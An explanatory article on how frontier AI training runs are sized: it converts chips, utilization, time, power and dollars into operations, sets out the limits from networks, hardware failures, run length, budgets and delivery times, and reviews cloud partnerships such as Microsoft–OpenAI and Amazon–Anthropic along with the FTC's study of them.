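# Compute access and the size of frontier AI training runs: what limits a run, and what investments reveal about the next one

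## What a training run uses and how computing capacity is measured

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts text or performs tasks well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models when they are released, run tens of thousands of specialized chips for months to train one. Some developers own their chips, and others rent them in data centers run by cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

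Deals for chips and data centers often become public long before the models do, and the figures in them are usually sums of money or amounts of electric power. Stargate, OpenAI's data center initiative, has a price of $500 billion. *AI energy use*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, gives Stargate a projected capacity of more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, with 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026. To estimate the size of OpenAI's next model from these figures, someone would have to convert dollars or gigawatts into chips, chips into a speed of calculation, and that speed into the amount of computation that goes into one model. Outsiders can only partly observe the conversion rate at each step.

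### Operations, runs and stages

Training compute is measured in FLOP. Our World in Data (2025) defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the form in which computers hold decimals). The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it took. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second, which has a similar abbreviation and is easily confused with FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed.

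A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it receives rewards for good results on tasks. Running the finished model, for users or inside the company, is called inference and does not count toward the run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that developers also exclude experiments, such as versions and branches they discard. A run size measured this way covers only the final run, although the company also paid for the chips used in the experiments.

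Run size matters because a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the computing used to train it grows, a finding known as scaling laws. Heim and Koessler note that lower error tends to go with greater capability. Better methods (algorithmic progress) gradually reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability.

### From chips to operations

Anyone who knows the hardware can calculate the size of a run by multiplying four numbers:

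run size = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization × time

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains each factor. The number of chips includes only those used for the run, which can be far fewer than the company has, because it also needs chips for research and for serving users. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's datasheet. For the H100, the most widely used chip in 2023 and 2024, made by Nvidia, it is close to 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Training usually takes two to four months for leading models.

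Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and for results from other chips across the network, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database of models, gives a narrower typical range of 30% to 50%. Teams that work hard to raise utilization get toward the top of that range. Researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft reached 43% to 52%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Outsiders can guess utilization more safely than the other three factors, because even a bad guess is seldom wrong by more than a factor of two.

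A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The same run takes 39 days at 30% utilization and 23 days at 50%. With ten times as many chips at 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations would also take 29 days. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model to exceed 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which the developer xAI released in February 2025.

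### From parameters and text to operations

Pretraining also allows a calculation that needs no knowledge of the hardware at all:

pretraining size ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from the two passes that the model makes over each token. The forward pass produces a prediction and uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how to correct the model. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's own parameters and how it depends on the layer's input. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass, so together they add 4 per parameter. Only active parameters are counted because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the idle ones require no arithmetic.

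The approximation ignores, among other things, the work that grows with text length. Erben and colleagues checked how much this matters for Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The implied training time is also plausible, since Meta's 16,384 H100s would need about 67 days for a run of that size at 40% utilization.

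Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when the details are public, because that avoids an assumption about utilization. Many recent frontier models don't have public details, so it relies on reports about chips and dates, which makes the estimates less precise. Its 90% range is a factor of 3 in either direction for a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 for a "likely" one, and a factor of 31 for a "speculative" one, such as its figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.

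The parameter formula also covers less of a run than it once did. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training computing, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now rely much more on later stages. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token before any parameter changes. To estimate that computing, an outsider would have to know how many attempts there were and how long they were. The hardware formula avoids this problem because it counts chip time regardless of what the chips were doing.

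### How the number format changes a chip's speed

A chip's peak speed depends on whether it holds each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. With fewer bits, the numbers are less precise but the chip can process more of them per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rough rule that halving the bits doubles the speed. An H100 that performs 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit has a peak near 2 × 10^15 in 8-bit, which on paper shortens the 29-day run to about two weeks.

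In practice the gain is smaller. In tests on its newer Blackwell chips, reported in *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, Nvidia found that 8-bit training ran 1.33 times as fast as 16-bit, and 4-bit 1.59 times as fast. The technical notes *Low precision training* cite a similar Nvidia estimate of a 38% speedup for 8-bit training of a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At 1.33 times the speed, the example run takes about 22 days. An analyst who doubles the peak speed in the hardware formula because the developer trains in 8-bit, but leaves utilization at 40%, overstates the size of the run by half. Utilization in this example is only about 27% when measured against the higher peak.

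The counting rules do not correct for numerical precision. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, so a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit reports a larger run from the same chips in the same time. The format a developer used is often unknown. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identifies it for only 272 of 837 notable models, and projects that 8-bit training will become standard around 2028. By November 2026, Epoch AI was already describing 8-bit and 4-bit as the common formats in AI, so an estimate that assumes 16-bit training for a new frontier model is probably too low.

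### Chips, H100-equivalents, gigawatts and dollars

Counting chips is the most direct way to measure capacity, but it treats old and new chips alike. The usual solution is to convert the count to H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The choice of unit greatly affects the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the roughly 800,000 TPUs that the chip designer Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents.

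H100-equivalents compare chips by their datasheet speeds and leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for some work. When Epoch AI took both into account for inference by AI agents, it found that the world's capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times when measured by 8-bit speed. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore get quite different amounts of work from their chips.

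Gigawatts are harder to convert, partly because announcements do not always make clear whether they mean power for the chips, the servers or the whole building. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies that by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, and by a further 1.08 for cooling and the building's other needs.

| What the gigawatt covers | Watts per H100 | H100s per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
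| The chips alone | 700 | about 1.43 million |
| Chips and servers ("IT power") | 1,274 | about 785,000 |
| The whole facility | 1,376 | about 727,000 |

The amount of computing per watt also changes with each generation of chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released in 2020. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that since mid-2024, the record for power at a single data center has doubled every 10 months and the record for computing every 7 months. At those rates, power grows about 2.3 times a year and computing about 3.3 times, so computing per gigawatt at the record site rises about 40% a year. A plan for 9 gigawatts in 2029 therefore can't be converted into computing capacity using the 2026 rate, let alone the H100's.

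A dollar figure for computing capacity may cover only the chips or the whole data center. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales of 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. For the newer Blackwell chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the group's sales estimates, uses prices from $33,000 to $49,000. These prices exclude servers, networks and buildings. A dollar figure may also be an annual cost. In Epoch AI's model, a data center with 1 gigawatt of IT power, operated by its owner, costs about $8.5 billion a year when the purchase price is spread over the life of the equipment. The assumed life of the servers and networks changes that figure by nearly a factor of two, from $13 billion if they last three years to $7 billion if they last seven.

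### Owning, renting and reserving

The price of a run depends just as much on whether the developer buys or rents the chips. Buying the 10,000 H100s in the example at $25,000 each costs $250 million, and the owner still has them when the run ends. Renting them for 29 days at $2.23 an hour each costs about $15 million. Either figure can fairly be called the cost of the run, though they differ by a factor of 16. Epoch AI's forecasts of "investment" in the largest training run refer to the purchase price of the whole cluster, including servers and cables.

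A developer that owns chips can use them as it likes but pays for them even when they stand idle, while one that rents pays by the hour. Rented chips can be counted in both the owner's and the renter's totals, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing a developer uses from the computing it owns. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has used Google's TPUs as a cloud customer, and Epoch AI also lists it as a direct buyer of TPUs from 2026.

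Reserving capacity means signing now to use it later, and the chips may not exist yet when the customer signs. The $2.23 price comes from the *'AI hardware' directory*, which records a 2022 offer from the cloud provider CoreWeave to reserve H100s for the first quarter of 2023, starting at that price per hour. The length of a reservation matters as much as its price. At $2.23 an hour, $1 billion pays for about 51,000 H100s for one year or 10,000 for five years, and the one-year reservation would allow a run five times as large in the same number of weeks. The number of chips therefore can't be calculated from a dollar commitment without knowing how long it lasts.

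Cloud credits are a prepaid balance that a developer can spend on one provider's services. They pay for renting chips but do not reserve any unless a reservation is included. A developer with a large balance may still have to wait, because a big run needs thousands of connected chips to be free at the same time.

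## How chips, time and money set an upper limit on a run

The hardware formula gives the size of a finished run, and also an upper limit on a future one if each factor is set to the largest value the developer could reach. The number of chips depends on how many can work together and how many will have arrived by the starting date. Competition limits the time, because newer models overtake one that spends too long in training. The budget limits chips and time jointly, since renting twice as many chips for half as long costs the same.

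### How many chips can work on one run

Training proceeds in steps, and the chips have to complete each step together. They process a batch of text, work out how every parameter should change, and pool the results so that all of them begin the next step with the same model. The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes a share of the batch, and communicates with the other groups once per step. Frontier models are too large for one chip, so developers also split up each copy. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips. Tensor parallelism divides the multiplications inside a layer, and the chips then have to exchange results after every one or two multiplications. Developers therefore use it only over the fastest links, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model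 Training*.

Distance slows these exchanges. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. A message to a nearby rack takes 7 times as long as a message within one rack, a message to another zone of the building takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Meta's design keeps each copy of the model inside a single zone or building, so only the once-per-step exchange has to travel between buildings.

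Delay alone would eventually stop runs from growing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out where. A common rule of thumb gives a model 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters and a batch of B tokens needs 20N/B steps. If the run has to finish in a fixed time, a larger model leaves less time for each step. But a step can't be shorter than the messages it requires, which number about four per layer:

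4 × layers × delay per message ≤ training time × B / (20 × N)

With 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, N can be at most about 400 trillion. This limits a run to about 2 × 10^31 operations, and adding chips would not raise the limit. Utilization starts to fall much earlier, at about 2 × 10^28 operations, because chips spend more time waiting for data. These results are theoretical, since testing them would take millions of chips, and they are sensitive to the batch size. With a more generous estimate of how large batches can get, Epoch AI puts the start of the decline at about 3 × 10^30. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run as of 2025, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, one fortieth of the 2 × 10^28 at which utilization starts to fall under the less generous estimate.

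Hardware failures cause problems at cluster sizes that developers have already reached. In ordinary training, one failed chip halts all the others, and the cluster restarts from the last saved copy of the model. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, cites Meta's record of 419 unexpected failures in 54 days while training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. With 32,000 chips, Meta still spent 95% to 97% of the time on useful training. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to restart, which left as little as 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, for useful training. At that rate, going from 32,000 chips to 100,000 would have multiplied useful work by only about 1.4.

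They fixed this by restarting only the copy of the model that contained the broken chip while the other copies continued. This cut the stoppage to about 3 minutes and raised the useful share to 80%. So the same 100,000 chips can do the work of 44,000 or 80,000, depending on software that an outsider is unlikely to know about.

Google has loosened the connection further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model without waiting for the others. A central program collects pieces of each copy in the background, merges whatever has arrived, and sends the result back. The team then simulated failures, assuming that each chip fails once a year.

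| Chips | Useful share of time, one group | Useful share of time, eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% |

The simulation doesn't measure the quality of the trained models, so the team also trained real models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on thousands of chips. Their test scores roughly matched those of models trained the usual way. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is close to what existing internet connections between data centers can carry. Frontier models are far larger than these, and the method may or may not work at that size.

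Developers already train frontier models in more than one place, over much faster links. *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, collects their statements that Google trained Gemini across several sites, OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5, and Microsoft has built a network to join its data centers in different regions. The number of chips in the largest data center is therefore no longer a safe upper limit for a run.

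Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States. Its 3.7 million chips would perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, and the sites would have a quarter of a second to exchange results. A signal would take 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 kilometers of fiber, so most of the quarter second would be spent transmitting the data, at 6 million gigabits a second. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion for the buildings. The plan depends on using batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a size extrapolated from published experiments.

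Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to run, and to split a cluster mainly when no one location can supply enough power. Volunteers or small firms can also train models by pooling chips over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that this kind of training is technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing this decade.

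### How long a run can usefully last

A developer could also get more operations from the same chips by running them longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why this stops paying off. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget for chips and wants the best possible model by a certain date. An early start gives the run more time. A later start gives it better chips and better methods. If the useful computing that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years that ends on the given date yields an amount proportional to

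L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If a run is longer than that, the developer would have gained more by waiting for better technology than it would have lost in training time.

The answer depends heavily on which kinds of progress are counted. Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years from better hardware alone, 1.2 years with better methods added, and 6.5 months with growing budgets as well. Epoch AI updated the calculation in 2025. It assumed that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year and methods 3 times a year, so g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.40, which gives 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI left out growing budgets, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips to a run already under way.

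Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), according to Epoch AI's data on 38 models. On that trend it reaches the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computing, so that growth would slow once runs reach the limit unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the growth in frontier training computing at 4.8 times a year, compared with 3.2 times if every run had lasted exactly one year.

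The least certain input is the rate at which methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate of about 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, which would shorten the best length to 5.7 months. Even if the inputs are right, a run can go somewhat past the best length and lose little. With g at 1.40, a 12-month run yields only 6% less than one of 8.6 months, so the argument against a one-year run is weak. The loss rises to 30% at 18 months, and the argument against a two-year run is strong.

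The theory also describes developers' behavior poorly. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which a student wrote in a mentorship program with Epoch AI, tested it on 95 past runs. The chips in them were on average two and a half years old, which is odd if developers time their runs to get the best hardware. New chips come out only every year or two, so waiting a few months would usually not have given developers better ones. The longest run lasted six months, within most of the theoretical limits, but many other theories would predict that too. In reply, Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the cost of a late release. It still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and methods keep improving quickly.

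Companies can move a half-trained model to new hardware. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case to *The longest training run* in which companies do this while budgets grow and methods improve. The best run length is then 10.2 months instead of 6.5. It isn't longer because the developer still chooses most of its training method at the start. Runs of several years would make sense if developers expected progress to slow down. Epoch AI calculates that with a limit of three years instead of one, run length would stop growing around 2031 rather than 2029.

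All of this applies to developers that buy their chips. A developer that rents has no old hardware to get its money's worth from, so it would do best to wait and then rent a huge number of chips for a few weeks just before the deadline. But no provider has that many connected chips free for that long.

### What a budget buys

For a renter, the conversion from money to operations needs only a price and a speed:

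run size = budget ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

An H100 at 40% utilization performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. At $2.23 an hour, the starting price in CoreWeave's 2022 offer, one dollar buys about 6.5 × 10^17 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million, and $1 billion would pay for about 6.5 × 10^26.

The inputs to this calculation often aren't public. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted OpenAI's research spending into operations this way, and they acknowledge guessing which chips the company used, their utilization and their price. Errors in these inputs multiply. If the true price is 50% above the assumed one and utilization is 30% instead of 40%, the budget buys half as many operations as the analyst estimated.

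The gap between the cost of buying chips and renting them for one run is just as wide for a whole cluster. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, the buildings cost $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion. If that cost is spread evenly over four years, as an illustration, a 100-day run accounts for about $16 billion. A developer can therefore rent a cluster for a run even if it couldn't afford to build one, but someone still has to pay the full $240 billion before the run can start, perhaps with borrowed money. Treating the $240 billion as the budget of a single run would overstate the run's size by a factor of about fifteen.

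### How long delivery takes

A developer also can't buy chips that haven't been made or data centers that haven't been built, however much money it has. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long a developer has to wait at different scales of investment in computing. "Fab" in the last two rows means a chip factory.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
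|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the wait. Investors like to see what one round of spending earns before they commit to the next, so longer waits delay every later round. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to around 2035.

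Building times vary widely. xAI finished the first stage of its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, planned for more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years. Connecting to the electricity grid can take longer than construction. According to Epoch AI, requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process. Some companies have avoided the queue with their own gas generators, though as of 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

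Epoch AI concedes that each tenfold increase could add only about half the delay it estimated, and that political will or automated construction could shorten the delays. The estimate also applies to a company's total stock of computing, which can grow slowly while its largest run grows fast. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of the chips they had.

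### Which limit binds

A developer might be able to get 50,000 H100s by its starting date, with a network that has room for 100,000. If it has 100 days (2,400 hours) before the planned release, the chips can supply 50,000 × 2,400 = 120 million chip-hours. A budget of $400 million would pay for 179 million chip-hours at a rent of $2.23 each. The run is therefore limited to 120 million chip-hours, or 1.7 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization.

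| What doubles | Chip-hours available | Chip-hours affordable | Largest run | What now limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 million | 179 million | 1.7 × 10^26 | chips delivered and days |
| Room in the network | 120 million | 179 million | 1.7 × 10^26 | chips delivered and days |
| Chips delivered | 240 million | 179 million | 2.6 × 10^26 | budget |
| Days | 240 million | 179 million | 2.6 × 10^26 | budget |
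| Budget | 120 million | 359 million | 1.7 × 10^26 | chips delivered and days |

Doubling only the budget or only the network doesn't make the run any larger. Doubling only the chips or only the days makes it 1.5 times as large, at which point the budget becomes the limit. A developer that doubled its budget along with either its chips or its days would get a run twice the size, 3.5 × 10^26. If it doubled the chips, its network would then be at capacity. The table also assumes that utilization stays at 40%, although Meta's failures show that twice as many chips do less than twice the work unless the software improves too. Doubling the time gives a run of 200 days, or about 6.6 months, which is within the 8.6-month limit, but doubling it again would exceed the limit at 13 months.

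Epoch AI's lead times suggest that money is usually the limit for a developer that needs less than $30 million worth of chips, because it can rent them almost immediately. For a developer that needs new data centers, the limit seems to be delivery. An extra billion dollars today may do nothing for its run next year but allow a larger one in two or three years.

Chips, time and money set no matching lower limit. The developer in the example could use a fifth of its 120 million chip-hours for the final run and the rest for experiments or to serve its users. It would then release a model trained with 3.5 × 10^25 operations under the same contracts. An outsider who knows the developer's chips, schedule and budget can conclude that a run of 10^27 operations is out of reach, but has no reason to expect a run of 1.7 × 10^26, because the developer may have better uses for the chips.

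## How cloud partnerships give AI developers access to chips

A developer that rents chips relies on a cloud provider to buy them, connect them and find power for them, often well before the training run starts. Several leading developers have secured access to chips by taking the provider on as an investor. The developer promises to spend much of the investment on the provider's cloud, and the provider supplies computing at a discount or reserves it for the developer.

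### Microsoft and OpenAI in 2019

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that its research took a lot of capital for computing. It could have covered the cost by building a product, but it thought that would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. Microsoft (2019) described a multiyear partnership to build a platform on Azure, its cloud service, and OpenAI agreed to move its services there. According to the post *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the New York Times that much of the money would eventually return to Microsoft.

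OpenAI's move to Azure was slow. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, reports signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still migrating in December 2020, 17 months after the deal. By then Microsoft had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, which Microsoft ranked among the five largest publicly disclosed in the world.

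### What each side gives and gets

In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest $1.25 billion in Anthropic through a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares, with an option to raise the total to $4 billion. In return, according to press reports cited by the FTC, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Spread evenly, that is $800 million a year, enough to rent about 41,000 H100 chips around the clock at the $2.23 an hour that CoreWeave once quoted for each.

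That is only a rough guide to what Anthropic could have used for training. Developers can also spend committed funds on inference and data storage, and Amazon rents out its own chip, Trainium, which has a different price and speed. The number of chips a commitment pays for also depends on the discount. Google publicly offers about 56% off some of its AI machines to customers who commit for three years, and at that rate a dollar rents 2.3 times as many chips as at the list price. FTC staff found that some partners received discounts significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but could not publish the figures. An outsider who knows the size of a commitment can therefore easily misjudge the number of chips by a factor of two.

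The investment may also cost the provider less than it seems. Patel (2023), in *Amazon Anthropic*, argued that Amazon was probably paying in cloud credits, which would make the headline figure almost meaningless. A $1 credit costs Amazon only what it spends to provide the service, and Amazon's profit margin could have been anywhere in a wide range. Patel relied partly on rumor and acknowledged that others believed Amazon was paying in dollars. Patel also argued that Anthropic's biggest difficulty was getting enough computing power to keep up with OpenAI and Google, which explains why it would accept either credits or dollars.

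The provider gets a large customer and a share of any rise in the developer's value. It also has some protection if the developer fails. One provider told its leadership that it could resell the AI hardware it built for its partner or use it internally. The provider also learns what to build next, and a provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI infrastructure needs.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

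These quotations come from internal documents that the FTC compelled the companies to produce. In January 2024, it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without bringing a case. It asked for the partnership agreements, the reasons for them and their practical effects, the companies' own analyses of competition, and anything the companies had already given to other governments. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025.

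The study covered three partnerships. Its investment and commitment figures come from press reports and company statements because staff could not disclose the confidential numbers.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
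| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

Staff concluded that developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud, and they called this circular spending. The proportion varies, and Anthropic's reported commitment to Google was larger than Google's investment, so the size of an investment does not show how much computing the developer has promised to buy. One provider had said publicly that different teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract. Staff doubted that the two were separate, because several companies' documents linked them and one provider listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership.

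OpenAI had agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider, a term the companies reaffirmed in 2023. Other contracts let developers work with competing clouds, but under conditions. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a model through its own service until the model was available on its partner's cloud.

The partners also collaborated on chip design. Anthropic worked with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, on future versions of Trainium, and OpenAI tested and helped refine Microsoft's Maia chip. One participant estimated that such work had improved the price-performance of its partner's chips. At least one provider also wanted to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

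A developer that adapts its models to one provider's chips finds it harder to leave. At the time of the study, Amazon and Google did not sell their chips, so a developer could not take them to another data center. Switching chips would also mean rewriting the software that communicates directly with the chip, since Amazon's tools worked only with Amazon's chips and Nvidia's CUDA only with Nvidia's. Spending commitments and fees for moving stored data could add to the cost of leaving.

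Staff were also concerned about developers without a partner, because a provider might limit other developers' access to computing to favor the one it part-owned. One provider complained in its documents that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. In 2023, a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time but couldn't sign long contracts. Staff did not know whether that had changed since. They reported no case of a provider withholding chips from a rival to help its partner.

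The study has other limits, most of which staff acknowledged. It is not a formal legal or economic analysis, and three partnerships may not represent the rest of the industry. To protect trade secrets, staff often wrote "one provider" or "at least one partnership", so readers can't tell which company a finding describes. Staff also did not collect data on the discounts that providers negotiate with customers outside the partnerships, so the study doesn't show whether the partners received unusually good prices or only those any customer of their size would get.

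All five commissioners voted to publish the study but disagreed about the section on its implications for competition. The chair, Lina Khan, said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, welcomed the evidence from company documents but objected to that section as speculation. He argued that a quick study of five companies couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry's future, and that readers should skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns but valued the more detailed account of how the partnerships worked.

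The dissenters accepted the chapters on spending commitments, discounts, exclusivity and chip design, so those findings are the safest to use. Their objection covers both switching costs and access for rivals, but it is stronger against the second. OpenAI's 17-month move to Azure had already happened, whereas a provider denying chips to its partner's rivals was only a possibility.

### More suppliers for each developer

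The partnerships have loosened since the study. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could offer all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's new products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's total revenue-share payments to Microsoft are now capped.

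This amendment dealt mainly with where OpenAI's customers can use its models. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had computing deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before the announcement. According to the news site index.vn, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that expanded an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. This is the same exchange that OpenAI made with Microsoft in 2019, at up to fifty times the size.

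OpenAI remains a major Microsoft customer, however. In October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to index.vn. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of what other companies' filings disclose about Anthropic, cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. According to those reports, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs, went to Microsoft. New contracts take time to turn into working data centers, so a developer can have contracts with several providers and still depend on one for most of its computing.

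Anthropic has spread its purchases more widely. Cape Fear Advisors traced large arrangements with Google and Amazon and a multiyear contract with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI. Anthropic has also leased about 400 megawatts at a Kentucky campus directly from TeraWulf, a data center developer, for delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. SpaceX rents it capacity for $1.25 billion a month in the Colossus data centers, which Anthropic's competitor xAI built. The FTC's staff had worried that owners of computing would keep it from rivals, but in this case the owner chose to rent it out.

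Amazon has also changed how it finances Anthropic. It provided $8 billion through notes before it delivered the computing. Under a newer credit facility, Anthropic can borrow more only as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing, so the money becomes available at about the same time as the chips it will pay for.

Using more suppliers makes a developer less dependent on any one of them, but its largest training run may not grow in proportion to its total compute. Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips need different software, and different suppliers' sites may lack the fast links needed to share a run. Capacity at Google, Amazon and SpaceX is more likely to support three separate jobs than one run three times the size. The total of a developer's contracts will therefore usually overstate the compute it can use for one model.

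### Buying chips with debt and leasing them out

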